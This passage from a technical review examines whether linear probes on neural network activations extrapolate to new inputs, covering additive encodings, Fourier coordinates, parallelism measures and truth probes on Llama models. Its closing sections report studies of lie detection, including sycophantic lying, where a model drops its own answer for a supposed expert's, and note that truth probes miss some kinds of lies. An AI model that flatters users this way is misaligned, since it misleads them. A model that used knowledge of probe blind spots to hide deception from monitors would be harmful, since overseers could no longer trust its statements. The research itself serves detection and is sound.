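The same reasoning applies to encodings. Suppose a network encodes the hour of the day as an angle θ and some other concept as s, equal to 1 or −1, with the activation (cos θ, sin θ, s). A probe that computes the angle from the first two coordinates will work for s = −1 even if its training data only had s = 1. The activation (ts, s) is linear in the quantity t for each value of s, but the direction for t reverses with s, as the direction for "black" did with each turn in Othello. A probe can therefore generalize to new combinations of concepts even if the encoding curves as its own concept's value changes, as long as the probe can fit the curve. The failures on new combinations come from encodings that depend on other concepts. Probes can also fail on values outside the training range, because an arbitrary f₁ can behave in any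 way there.

In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) studied simulated pictures of two moving balls. As a ball moves, the pixels change in a highly nonlinear way, but the picture is still the sum of two images, one for each ball. The training pictures never showed both balls high up. A decoder that adds up one learned image per object could still generate pictures with both balls high up, while an unrestricted decoder could not. The sum is only an approximation for real scenes, where one object can hide another. The decoders researchers use in practice handle this with masks that depend on all the objects at once, and Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover these decoders.

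### Extrapolating interactions

Additivity is not strictly necessary either, but some other rule has to take its place. In a two-by-two table with 2 and 6 in the top row and 4 at the bottom left, the three known entries fit both an additive rule, which makes the missing entry 6 + 4 − 2 = 8, and a multiplicative rule, which makes it 6 × 4 / 2 = 12.

Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, proved that a generalised form of the multiplicative rule also extrapolates. In their setting, the expected label is the dot product of a vector for x and a vector for y, and the training data cover three of the four blocks of a table of x–y pairs. Every vector component that matters in the missing block must also vary in the diagonally opposite block, because otherwise the training data can't determine its effect there.

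Noise can sometimes supply the missing information. In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) consider data in which only one factor is active at a time, such as tests of each drug alone. They call the additive case straightforward and extend it to a class of interactions. Suppose the response to doses x₁ and x₂ is exp(x₁ + x₂ + ε), where ε is random noise centred on zero. The median response is 1 with no drug and about 2.7 with a dose of 1 of either drug. Adding the two effects predicts a median of 4.4 for both together, but the true median is 7.4. Some samples given a dose of 1 of only one drug happen to have ε = 1, and their response is also 7.4, so the spread of responses to single drugs shows how the curve continues. This works only if the noise enters before the nonlinear function is applied and the response always rises or always falls as the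 noise grows. It also covers only doses within the range tested for each drug alone.

In *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (November 2026), Aragam, Lyu and Yang studied nonlinear factor models, in which the factors' effects on the observation need not be additive. A nonlinear function, called the decoder, turns hidden factors into an observation, with some added noise. The factors follow a normal distribution. One training environment is a baseline, and each of the others raises the average of one factor. With two factors, the training averages are (0, 0), (a, 0) and (0, a), and the task is to generate data for (a, a). Aragam and colleagues proved that after fitting a ReLU network to all the environments together by maximum likelihood, the distribution it generates for (a, a) converges to the true one as the amount of data grows.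 The same holds for any combination of shifts, so with 20 factors, 21 environments cover more than a million combinations.

The theorem's conditions on f are mild, but those on the data are demanding. The decoder may stretch or shrink distances only by a bounded factor. The shifts must affect every factor, and each environment must contribute a fair share of the samples. The fitting procedure also uses the true distribution of the factors in each environment, which someone studying a language model would not normally have. And because a normal distribution gives every region some probability, combinations near (a, a) are very rare in training but still possible. If a = 5, the second factor exceeds 5 in about three of every ten million samples from the environment (5, 0). The theorem describes the limit of unlimited data and gives no convergence rate, so we can't use it to predict how well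 a network would do with a realistic number of samples.

In this result, the hidden factors combine by addition, since (a, 0) plus (0, a) is (a, a), and the nonlinearity comes afterwards. A network could therefore handle new combinations correctly if it has learned how the hidden factors combine, even when its activations at some layer are not additive, though a linear probe on that layer could still fail.

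### Coordinates that suit the target

How well an encoding extrapolates also depends on which quantity is read from it. Suppose a network encodes the date as a running count of days n along one direction. A linear probe can then recover n for any year, but the predictions of a small neural network probe fitted to the weekdays in one month need not repeat every seven days in the next. If the network instead encodes the angle 2πn/7 on a circle, a weekday probe fitted to a single week works for every date, because all Mondays have the same activation. For the same reason, no probe can recover the week from this encoding, so neither encoding extrapolates better in general.

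Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, measured how large this effect can be. They trained two MLPs with the same architecture to predict sin x for x between −π and π, then tested them between π and 3π. The first received x itself, and the second received the *Fourier coordinates* (sin x, cos x). Both had an error of 0.3% within the training range. Outside it, the first had an error of 155.9% and the second 0.3%. The Fourier coordinates place every x on a circle that the training data already cover, so the second network only had to interpolate, even for x far outside the training range.

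The second network's success is not surprising, since sin x is both the target and one of its inputs. More importantly, performance within the training range did not reveal the difference between the networks. A polynomial with terms up to x⁹ matches the sine to within about 1% on that range but diverges from it outside. If that polynomial had been the true function, the network with Fourier coordinates would have been wrong by 99.8% outside the range. Aguilar and colleagues also proved a limit for noisy data. If two candidate functions differ by 0.01 on average (root mean square) over the training range and the noise has standard deviation 1, no test on 100 examples can be guaranteed to pick the right one more than 52% of the time.

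In these experiments, models need the right coordinates to extrapolate reliably, but the right coordinates are not enough. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of a planet's orbital period is a linear function of the logarithms of its distance from its star and the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to 1,881 known planets that orbit their stars within half the Earth's distance from the Sun, and tested them on 481 planets that orbit farther out.

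| Target | Inputs | Model | Error inside training range | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin x | x | MLP | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| sin x | sin x, cos x | MLP | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Orbital period | Distance, star's mass | MLP | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| Orbital period | Their logarithms | MLP | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| Orbital period | Their logarithms | Linear regression | 4.2% | 3.8% |

Taking logarithms turns the relation into a straight line, but unlike the circle, it doesn't bring distant planets back into the training range. The model still has to extend the line beyond that range, which linear regression does automatically and the MLP did not do. The comparison between the last two rows tests the claim about the probe, and it favours the linear probe. Xu and colleagues' work on ReLU networks would suggest this result when the target is linear in the inputs and the training data cover few directions.

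Extrapolation also depends on how well the training examples cover the inputs. In a test with d periodic inputs, Aguilar and colleagues found that even the exact Fourier coordinates needed roughly 4ᵈ examples, or about 65,000 for eight inputs. Giving the network Fourier coordinates for only some inputs can be worse than giving it none. With four interacting inputs, doing so raised the error outside the training range from 0.353 to between 0.503 and 0.599. Coordinates with a frequency 10% too low produced a smaller error than the exact ones within the training range (0.004 against 0.008), but an error about 30 times larger outside it.

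A test on medical images suggests that useful coordinates need not come from an exact formula. An image classifier trained to detect tumours in tissue from three hospitals had an AUROC of about 0.998 on tissue from those hospitals, but 0.754 on tissue from another hospital that was stained differently. Correcting the colours with a physical model of how dyes absorb light raised this to 0.984. Standardising the colour channels of each image worked equally well, at 0.987, whereas randomly changing the colours lowered the AUROC to 0.631.

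Aguilar and colleagues also propose choosing between coordinates by holding back labelled examples from just outside the training range and keeping whichever coordinates predict them best. In 300 trials with the sine, this method picked the Fourier coordinates every time. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests on held-out examples from within the range, picked them 81% of the time and otherwise chose a polynomial. Someone building a probe for a numerical quantity could use the same method with a few labels from slightly beyond the range. For a new subject domain or a long role-play, it is much less clear which examples would count as just outside the training data.

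## Experiments that measure an encoding's geometry and then test it

The theorems apply to exactly additive encodings, but the encodings in trained networks are only approximately additive. Researchers have therefore measured how close particular networks come to additivity and then tested whether the closer ones do better on new inputs. Most of these experiments test a probe, so they bear on the claim about the encoding. One also tests a language model's own answers.

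### Why random features allow a linear readout

A linear probe can recover coordinates even from a network with random weights, which Kutluozen and colleagues explain with a known result about random features. Suppose each unit of a network computes a function ψ(x) of the input, drawn at random from a large family of functions. Many smooth quantities z(x) equal the average of βψ(x) over the whole family, where each function has its own fixed weight β. The d units of the network are a random sample of the family, so the sample average

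(β₁ψ₁(x) + … + β_dψ_d(x)) / d

is an estimate of z(x). It is also a weighted sum of activations, which is exactly what a linear probe computes. Its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest value a unit can take and R grows with the size of the weights that z requires.

A linear probe can therefore read such quantities from any wide enough network, even one that has learned nothing about them. But the bound covers only the average error on inputs like those in the data, so a random network may still extrapolate badly.

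### Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration

Kutluozen and colleagues propose running the regression in the opposite direction as well. *Reverse predictivity* is the share of the variation in the activations f(x) that a linear function of the concepts z(x) explains:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

Here E is the average over inputs, and W and μ minimize the error. Suppose a representation has 100 coordinates, each with variance 1. Two concepts each have their own coordinate, and the other 98 coordinates have no linear relation to either concept. A linear probe recovers both concepts perfectly, but reverse predictivity is 2/100 = 0.02.

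A low reverse predictivity score has two possible causes, with different implications for extrapolation. The other 98 coordinates might be curved functions of the two concepts, or they might encode 98 other concepts additively. The score is 0.02 in both cases.

*Spectral concentration* uses only the directions in which the activations vary most. For r independent concepts, the researcher takes the r leading principal components, rescales each to variance 1, and averages the share of each component's variance that a linear function of the concepts explains. If the 98 other coordinates had variance 0.5, the two concepts would be the leading components, and spectral concentration would be 1, although reverse predictivity would be only 0.04.

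### A less linear network that extrapolated as well

In the simulation with the flat sheet and the saddle, Kutluozen and colleagues also trained a third network, this one without the penalty on large weights. To test extrapolation, they fitted a linear probe only to points within 0.8 of the square's centre, about half of the square, and scored it on the rest. The table gives the results for networks with 1,024 units.

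| Network | Reverse predictivity | Spectral concentration | Probe's R² outside its training region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with penalty | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Trained, no penalty | 0.78 | near 1 | 0.996 |
| Random weights | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.892 |

The probe on the random network did worst, which is consistent with the claim about the encoding, and it fell further behind at smaller widths. The comparison between the two trained networks is evidence against the claim. In the network trained without the penalty, about a fifth of the variation in the activations was not linear in the coordinates, yet the probe extrapolated practically as well as in the network trained with it. This makes sense because a probe computes only w · x, so curvature at right angles to w cannot change its score.

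The weight penalty probably affects the geometry through the network's own linear readout. Reading a coordinate from a direction with little variation requires large weights, so penalising them favours encodings in which the coordinates account for most of the variation.

The two trained networks differed only in the penalty, so the simulation shows that training pressure causes the geometry to change, and that this particular change hardly affects extrapolation. But only the probe had to extrapolate, because both networks had learned from points all over the square, with a training objective that rewarded linear readability everywhere. The simulation therefore doesn't test the claim about the model.

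### Carrying a probe from one drawing style to another

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested six pretrained vision transformers, image networks with the same basic architecture as language models. Four belong to the DINO family, which learns from unlabelled images. DeiT learned from labelled images, and CLIP learned by matching images to captions. A program drew the same scenes of four people and two animals in an underwater style and a Western style. The researchers trained linear probes to recover the figures' positions in one style and applied them to the other, after subtracting each style's mean activation. Transfer in the table is the correlation between predicted and true positions in the new style.

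| Network | Reverse predictivity | Spectral concentration | Transfer | Transfer with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 0.257 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| DINOv3-B | 0.188 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L | 0.169 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.224 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| DeiT-B | 0.186 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| CLIP-B | 0.174 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Randomly weighted copies of these six networks had a reverse predictivity of only 0.02 to 0.03. Five of the copies transferred far worse than the pretrained originals, while the copy of CLIP transferred almost as well as the original. A randomly weighted copy of ResNet-50, an older kind of image network, had lower reverse predictivity than the pretrained version but transferred better (0.46 against 0.27).

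Across the six pretrained transformers, transfer correlates only weakly with reverse predictivity (about 0.2) and more strongly with spectral concentration (about 0.5), but six networks are too few to establish either relationship. DINOv3-L has the lowest reverse predictivity and the highest transfer.

The probes were also less accurate between styles than within one. With activations averaged over the whole image, the correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 between styles for DINOv3-B, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for its random copy. All these probes used the same penalty on large weights, which put the random features at a disadvantage. When the researchers tuned the penalty for each network, the pretrained network's lead in correlation was 0.22 within a style and 0.42 between styles, so pretraining helped more between styles.

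Correlation does not depend on the scale of the predictions, much as AUROC does not depend on the threshold. R² does depend on scale, and the transferred DINOv3-B probe had an R² of −58.8, far worse than always guessing the average position. Rescaling the probe's output using labelled images from the new style raised R² to 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

Geometry and transfer diverged more clearly in tests on simpler images. Kutluozen and colleagues used dSprites, a standard dataset of images that each show one plain shape, and held out half of the combinations of two factors. The random copy of DINOv3-B had a reverse predictivity of 0.61, against 0.09 for the pretrained network. A random network's activations stay close to the pixels, and the shape's position and size account for much of the pixel variation in these images. But on the held-out combinations, the random network's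 probe had an R² of 0.17, against 0.42 for the pretrained one. The probes' scores on familiar combinations were about the same (0.16 and 0.42), so accuracy on familiar inputs predicted the held-out results better than reverse predictivity did.

All of these comparisons are correlational. Pretraining changes much more than linearity, so a pretrained network's advantage over its random copy can't be attributed to linearity alone.

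### Additivity and accuracy on unseen combinations

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* proves that stable extrapolation requires an additive, orthogonal encoding, and also reports how close existing vision models' encodings are to additive. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh measured the CLIP and DINO families and SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learns from captioned images. They estimated a vector for each concept value by averaging the centred activations of all images with that value. They then added the vectors for each image's values and computed how much of the variation in the activations these sums explained.

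The score uses only the part of the activation that the concept probes read, rescaled so that a few strong directions can't dominate. Discarding the rest fixes one problem with reverse predictivity, which penalizes an encoder for also encoding other things. A score of 1 means exact additivity. Pretrained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and networks with random weights between 0.12 and 0.42.

To test extrapolation, the researchers trained linear probes on 10% of all combinations and tested them on combinations left out of training. In all three datasets, models with higher additivity scores had higher accuracy, and a CLIP model with random weights scored low on both measures. The relationship held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations. It also held when the researchers used CLIP's encodings of written descriptions as the probes instead of training probes.

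Vectors for different concepts were also closer to orthogonal in the pretrained models, with average cosines of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the random network.

Two features of the design weaken this evidence that additivity causes extrapolation. The models differ in size, training data and training method, so a better model may do better on both measures for some other reason. The two measures are also not independent, because the additivity score covers only the part of the activation that the probes use. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh prove that this part is exactly additive if each probe gives one fixed score when the value it detects is present and another when it is absent. Real probes' scores vary, but accurate probes tend to raise the additivity score.

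A given additivity score also doesn't correspond to a fixed accuracy. In the four-corner example, when the fourth activation lay at (−0.5, 1), the score was 0.87 and two of the four probes for A got the missing corner wrong. When it lay at (0.5, 1), the score was 0.99 and all four probes got the corner right.

These vision results only partly carry over to language models. Most of the images came from datasets where the researchers knew every relevant factor and could obtain every combination, but there is no comparable list of factors for ordinary text. The encoders also computed each activation from a single image, whereas a language model's activation depends on all the earlier text. The closest parallel in language is a probe for isolated words or sentences.

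### Parallel directions and transfer

Neuroscientists had already developed measures that address transfer more directly. In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (2020), Bernardi, Benna and colleagues treated a variable as abstract if a decoder for it also worked in task conditions it hadn't been trained on.

*Cross-condition generalisation performance* (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear classifier on conditions left out of its training. Three two-valued variables give eight conditions, four for each value of the variable the classifier predicts. The researcher trains the classifier on three conditions from each side, tests it on the remaining two, and averages the accuracy over all 16 ways of choosing them.

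The *parallelism score* measures whether a variable shifts the activation in the same direction in each condition. The researcher pairs each condition where the variable has one value with a condition where it has the other, subtracts the mean activations within each pair, and averages the cosines between the resulting difference vectors. With four conditions for each value, there are 24 possible pairings, and the score is the highest average among them. A score of 1 means that all the difference vectors in the best pairing point the same way.

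For the activation (a, c·ab), which contains an exclusive-or of strength c, switching a from −1 to 1 moves the activation by (2, 2c) when b = 1 and by (2, −2c) when b = −1. The cosine between these shifts is

(1 − c²) / (1 + c²)

A probe's score shrank by exactly this factor when b changed, so here the parallelism score predicts both the size and the sign of the probe's output.

The score does not predict whether the threshold still works. In the example with the fourth activation at (−0.5, 1), the score is a perfect 1, but a probe for A trained on the two points with B = −1 misclassifies one of the other two. A probe trained on the points with B = 1 classifies both of the others correctly, so the average accuracy is 75%.

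Bernardi and colleagues found that the neurons they recorded encoded several variables in an abstract format. The neurons' activity was still high-dimensional, so a linear classifier could decode many other variables too. Activity can be both abstract and high-dimensional because the parallelism score ignores variation that is the same on both sides of a pair. This is consistent with the simulation in which a network with lower reverse predictivity extrapolated just as well.

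Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived a formula for the effect of parallelism on transfer. Suppose a probe learns to tell squares from circles using only red objects, and then has to classify blue ones. Let α be the cosine between the red and blue shape directions, D the distance between the mean activations of blue squares and blue circles, and σ the spread of the blue scores. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the error rate is about

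Φ(−αD / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When D is 4σ, the error is 2% for α = 1, 16% for α = 0.5, and 50% for α = 0. In a ReLU network trained on artificial data, the measured error followed this formula throughout training. The formula assumes that the researcher has already moved the threshold to the midpoint of the blue scores, so it covers only the probe's direction.

### How networks learn parallel directions and nonlinearities weaken them

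Yang and colleagues also solved the learning process exactly for a simple network without nonlinearities. It receives objects with two shapes and two colours. Let ν be the strength of the exclusive-or of shape and colour relative to shape alone, measured in variance. Then the parallelism of the shape directions is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), which is the expression above with ν in place of c². If ν has the value νₓ in the inputs and νᵧ in the training targets, a network with one hidden layer ends training at

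α = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

For νₓ = 0.39 and νᵧ = 0.08, this gives 0.70. If the targets are clean labels for shape and colour, νᵧ is 0 and the directions become perfectly parallel, however entangled the inputs were. The targets in next-word prediction are not clean labels like these, so this result gives less reason to expect perfectly parallel directions in a language model.

When the initial weights are small and the targets or inputs are clean enough, parallelism rises almost to 1 during training and can stay there for a long time before it falls to the value in the formula. Parallelism also increases with depth if the targets are cleaner than the inputs. Small image networks trained on coloured cubes and spheres showed the same effects of initial weights and depth.

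Yang and colleagues proved that, in an infinitely wide layer, applying a ReLU or the smoother function erf never increases the magnitude of parallelism. A layer with two units shows how much parallelism a ReLU can remove. Let the units compute a + b and a − b, where a and b are each −1 or 1. Before the ReLU, switching a from −1 to 1 moves the activation by (2, 2) whatever b is, so the two shifts are parallel. After the ReLU, the same switch moves it by (2, 0) when b = 1 and by (0, 2) when b = −1. These shifts are at right angles, and a probe trained with b = 1 is at chance when b = −1. A linear probe trained on both values of b can still read a perfectly by adding the two units. Deeper layers can still be more parallel than earlier ones, because the learned weights between the nonlinearities can restore parallelism.

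The researchers used this result to improve probes on Google's language model Gemma 4 E2B. They took 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. They trained probes on half of the pairs to tell the two languages apart, and tested them on the other half. Then they removed the nonlinearity from the feed-forward part of the model's last layer and repeated the test. The average cosine between the pairs' difference vectors rose from 0.207 to 0.242, and it increased for all 18 translation directions. Average accuracy on unseen words rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, and accuracy fell only for French to Spanish.

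This is causal evidence because the researchers changed the geometry and the probe improved, although removing a nonlinearity may also alter other properties of the activations. The effect is small, and the shift is mild because the test words express the same contrast as the training words. At baseline, the probes were right 94% of the time even though the difference vectors had a cosine of only 0.2 with one another. Averaging over many pairs cancels much of what is specific to each word. If 40 difference vectors have equal lengths and pairwise cosines of 0.207, their average has a cosine of about 0.43 with the difference vector of a new pair.

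### Language models inferring a hidden rule

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) is the most direct test of the claim about the model. Each trial of its task shows a language model one of four made-up words, such as "baf", and the correct response is "left" or "right". Two hidden contexts have opposite answers for every word, and the context switches without warning after 15 to 32 trials. The model receives the history of words, correct responses and rewards as text and must choose the next response.

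After a switch, the first error shows that the context has changed. A model that has learned the structure can then reverse its answers to the other three words immediately, while one that has learned each word's answer separately has to relearn all four. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on the first new word after the error was significantly above chance. This criterion was met in 16.2% of the sessions with eleven open-weight models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

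The researchers then compared how the context was encoded in sessions with and without inference. They trained context classifiers on two of the words and tested them on the other two.

| Measure, for activations just before the response | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding accuracy for the context | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| CCGP for the context, across words | 0.754 | 0.850 |
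| Parallelism score for the context, across words | 0.407 | 0.495 |
| CCGP for the word, across contexts | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The context encoding was more parallel in sessions with successful inference than in those without, especially in the upper layers, while the encoding of the word itself was almost the same in both. Model size may account for part of the difference, because the comparison pools sessions from different models, and larger models showed inference far more often and tended to have more parallel context encodings. But within the sessions that showed inference, the context encoding was also weaker on error trials, which model size can't explain.

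However, a generalisable linear encoding was not enough for inference. Just before a new word appeared, CCGP for the context, this time measured across combinations of response and reward, was 0.884 in sessions without inference and 0.911 in sessions with it. In the models that failed, a linear probe for the context could still generalise to new conditions, but the models did not use this information to choose the right answer.

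Zeng and Wang also changed the geometry by retraining the models with a loss that rewarded only parallel difference vectors for context, response and reward, without the usual objective of predicting text. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first new word after a switch rose from 45% to 63%. Applying the loss only to the lower layers raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Applying it to the upper layers raised accuracy by about 21 points. Ordinary training on sequences from the task, with different made-up words, raised the share of sessions with inference more, to 76.1%. It also made the context directions more parallel, although its objective did not explicitly train for this.

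Retraining the activations in this way improves the model's own answers, which is stronger evidence than any correlation between geometry and accuracy. It is less clear whether parallelism itself caused the improvement. The researchers computed the loss by sorting activations by the true context and the correct response, so the training signal contained the answers the model had to infer. Making the directions for "left" and "right" consistent may simply have taught the model to work out the correct response. A comparison with models trained to make the same labels linearly decodable, without making their directions parallel, would separate the two explanations.

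## Truth probes carried to new domains

Researchers have tested truth probes on more new domains than probes for almost any other concept, and they have disagreed about the results since 2023. Most of these probes are linear, and most work well in the domain they were trained on. These experiments only partly address whether linearly encoded concepts extrapolate more reliably, because they test whether a linearly decodable concept transfers but don't compare it with one that the model encodes nonlinearly.

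### How the dispute began

Marks and Tegmark concluded in 2023 that large enough language models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. Directions they fitted on one topic often distinguished true statements from false ones on another, and some directions fitted on number comparisons even worked on translations.

In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that truth classifiers Azaria and Mitchell had trained on a model's activations did not generalise to negated versions of the same statements. Those classifiers were MLPs, but linear probes trained only on affirmative statements have the same problem. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation that year. They described two directions in the activations. True statements score higher than false ones along the first, whether or not they are negated, but the order reverses for negated statements along the second. Both directions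 separate true from false affirmative statements, so training only on those can't distinguish one direction from the other.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to expect a general truth direction. The paper describes a one-layer transformer trained on text in which true statements appeared with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. Tracking whether the preceding text was true helped the network predict what came next. It memorised individual facts within a few steps, and later learned to separate true from false linearly. This explains why a model might encode truth in the same way across topics that share documents, but not obviously why it would use the same direction for a lie that flatters a user.

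### Negation and the choice of layer

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training sentences were of the form "The city of Paris is in France", and the test sentences included negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative sentences. On negated sentences, however, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false sentences as more likely to be true than true ones. Probes from the middle layers got both kinds right.

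The researchers then measured how much of the truth-related variation each of Bürger's two directions explained. At layer 7, the sign-reversing direction explained about 38% and the stable one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about a third, and in later layers the stable direction explained more. The sign-reversing feature is the exclusive-or of truth and negation. The ratio at layer 7 suggests a c² of nearly 4, and any value above 1 is enough to invert a probe.

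So the failure on negation was partly due to which layer researchers probed. Testing on affirmative sentences does not reveal the problem, because probes from layers 6 and 20 are both highly accurate on them.

Choosing a later layer did not help with harder statements. One task asked whether exactly two of five cities were in Germany. A probe trained on that task had an AUROC of 0.82, but a probe trained on the two-city version, which needs no real counting, scored 0.57. Probes trained on one-operation sums also did worse on sums with two operations, and worse still on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that harder statements are also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

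Putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the results. The directions for simple facts became almost orthogonal to those fitted without the question, but transfer from arithmetic to simple facts improved. Probes trained on two-operation sums, which had transferred poorly, now averaged 0.96 on the simple factual tasks. The question may make the model prepare a yes or no, which it encodes in much the same way whatever the subject. A probe trained this way may be detecting the coming answer.

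### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

The broadest test is *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), which used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for its main experiments. The researchers collected true and false statements of five types:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
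- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, which they adapted from an existing dataset of everyday moral judgements

They also built two datasets of lies. For *sycophantic lying*, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions to find out which answer it believed. They then asked again, adding an introduction from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model abandoned its own answer for the expert's. They paired each lie with an honest case that had the same question and expert, but in which the expert preferred the answer the model believed.

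For *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues labelled false statements as honest, because the user had asked for them, and true statements as lies, because they broke the user's expectation.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any domain | The same domain | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
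| Any of the five truth types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | about 0.28 |

Probes for each of the five truth types generally worked well on the other four, but they were barely better than chance on the two kinds of lying. A single probe trained on all the domains together performed about as well on each as the best individual probe.

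The score of 0.28 partly reflects the labels. A probe trained on the inverted set learns to score false statements as honest, and if it does so by tracking literal truth, it will rank ordinary statements backwards. Reversing its sign would give an AUROC of 0.72. But the instruction to pretend seems to have changed the encoding of truth in some way other than flipping its sign. A probe that tracked literal truth everywhere would score close to 0 on the inverted set, whereas the ordinary truth probes scored about 0.55.

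### Measuring whether two probes agree

Azizian and colleagues had reported in 2025 that truth directions for different tasks were nearly orthogonal, which suggested that models encode truth separately for each task. Ying and colleagues found the same thing with ordinary cosine similarity. It was near zero for most pairs of domains, whether or not probes transferred between them. They replaced it with the *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*:

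cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. The covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data is w_AᵀΣw_B, so the whole expression is the correlation between those scores. It measures whether the probes score the same examples similarly, even if their weights differ.

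Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 100 and 0.01. The probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of −0.98, so they seem to point in almost opposite directions. But they differ only in the sign of their weight on the second coordinate, which hardly varies, so their Mahalanobis cosine is +0.98. Real activations have a similar imbalance. In this study, most of their variation lay in fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions.

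Across all pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues leave explaining this close fit to future work, but much of the fit probably follows from how the Mahalanobis cosine is defined. The probe trained on the test domain ranks that domain's examples almost perfectly, so another probe that ranks them similarly must also match the labels closely.

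The measure has limited practical use because computing it requires a probe trained on labels from the new domain, and those labels would be enough to test the old probe directly. It therefore can't predict transfer to a domain without labels. It does show that a near-zero ordinary cosine is poor evidence that a model encodes truth separately in each domain.

### One probe for all domains

A single probe can work in every domain even if the domains do not share a direction. Let a be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and suppose that a network encodes truth as (a, 0, 0) in geography, (0, a, 0) in logic and (0, 0, a) in answers to a flattering user. The encoding is linear within each domain, but a probe fitted on geography is (1, 0, 0), which gives 0 for every statement in logic. A probe fitted on both is (1, 1, 0), which is right in both but gives 0 for every statement in the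 third domain. Likewise, a probe fitted on any other pair of domains fails in the remaining one. If the encoding were additive, truth would have the same vector in all three domains.

Ying and colleagues argue that real models lie between these extremes, with some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in several and some that work in only one. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process with new probes. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a scenario about insider trading, and the next few also worked across domains. After removing these shared directions, they still found directions that worked well in one domain and were close to chance in the others.

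In another test, the researchers erased everything a linear probe could use to recognise one type of truth. Probes for the remaining types still worked perfectly in their own domains, but each now transferred to some domains and not to others. A model of overlapping directions fitted to these results gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains.

The experiments make a good case for partial sharing, but they don't establish how well a joint probe would do on a kind of lie that nobody has collected examples of. Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that the accuracy of probes trained on a single dataset fell by about 25% on new tasks, and that training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer. But a probe that Ying and colleagues trained on four truth types together reached only 0.62 on sycophantic lying. They recommend training on the most diverse data possible, and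 warn that new forms of deception may still escape detection.

### Steering and post-training

The direction that best predicts truth across domains may not be one the model uses. Ying and colleagues tested this on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions. They shifted the activations at layer 15 along each direction and measured the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, raising the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%, but the general direction narrowed it by 0.07.

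Both effects are small, and the specific directions had an advantage in the comparison because most of them came from factual datasets and the test questions were factual. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one, so the general direction may have done badly because it included variation related to sycophancy. It raised the probability of both answers, but more for the wrong one.

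The researchers also compared chat models with the base models they were trained from. Probes trained on four truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 and 0.59. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only with a much stronger penalty on large weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change might explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The change could equally result from training that rewarded agreement, since the experiment compares finished models and does not alter the geometry to see how behaviour changes.

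### How much the wording gives away

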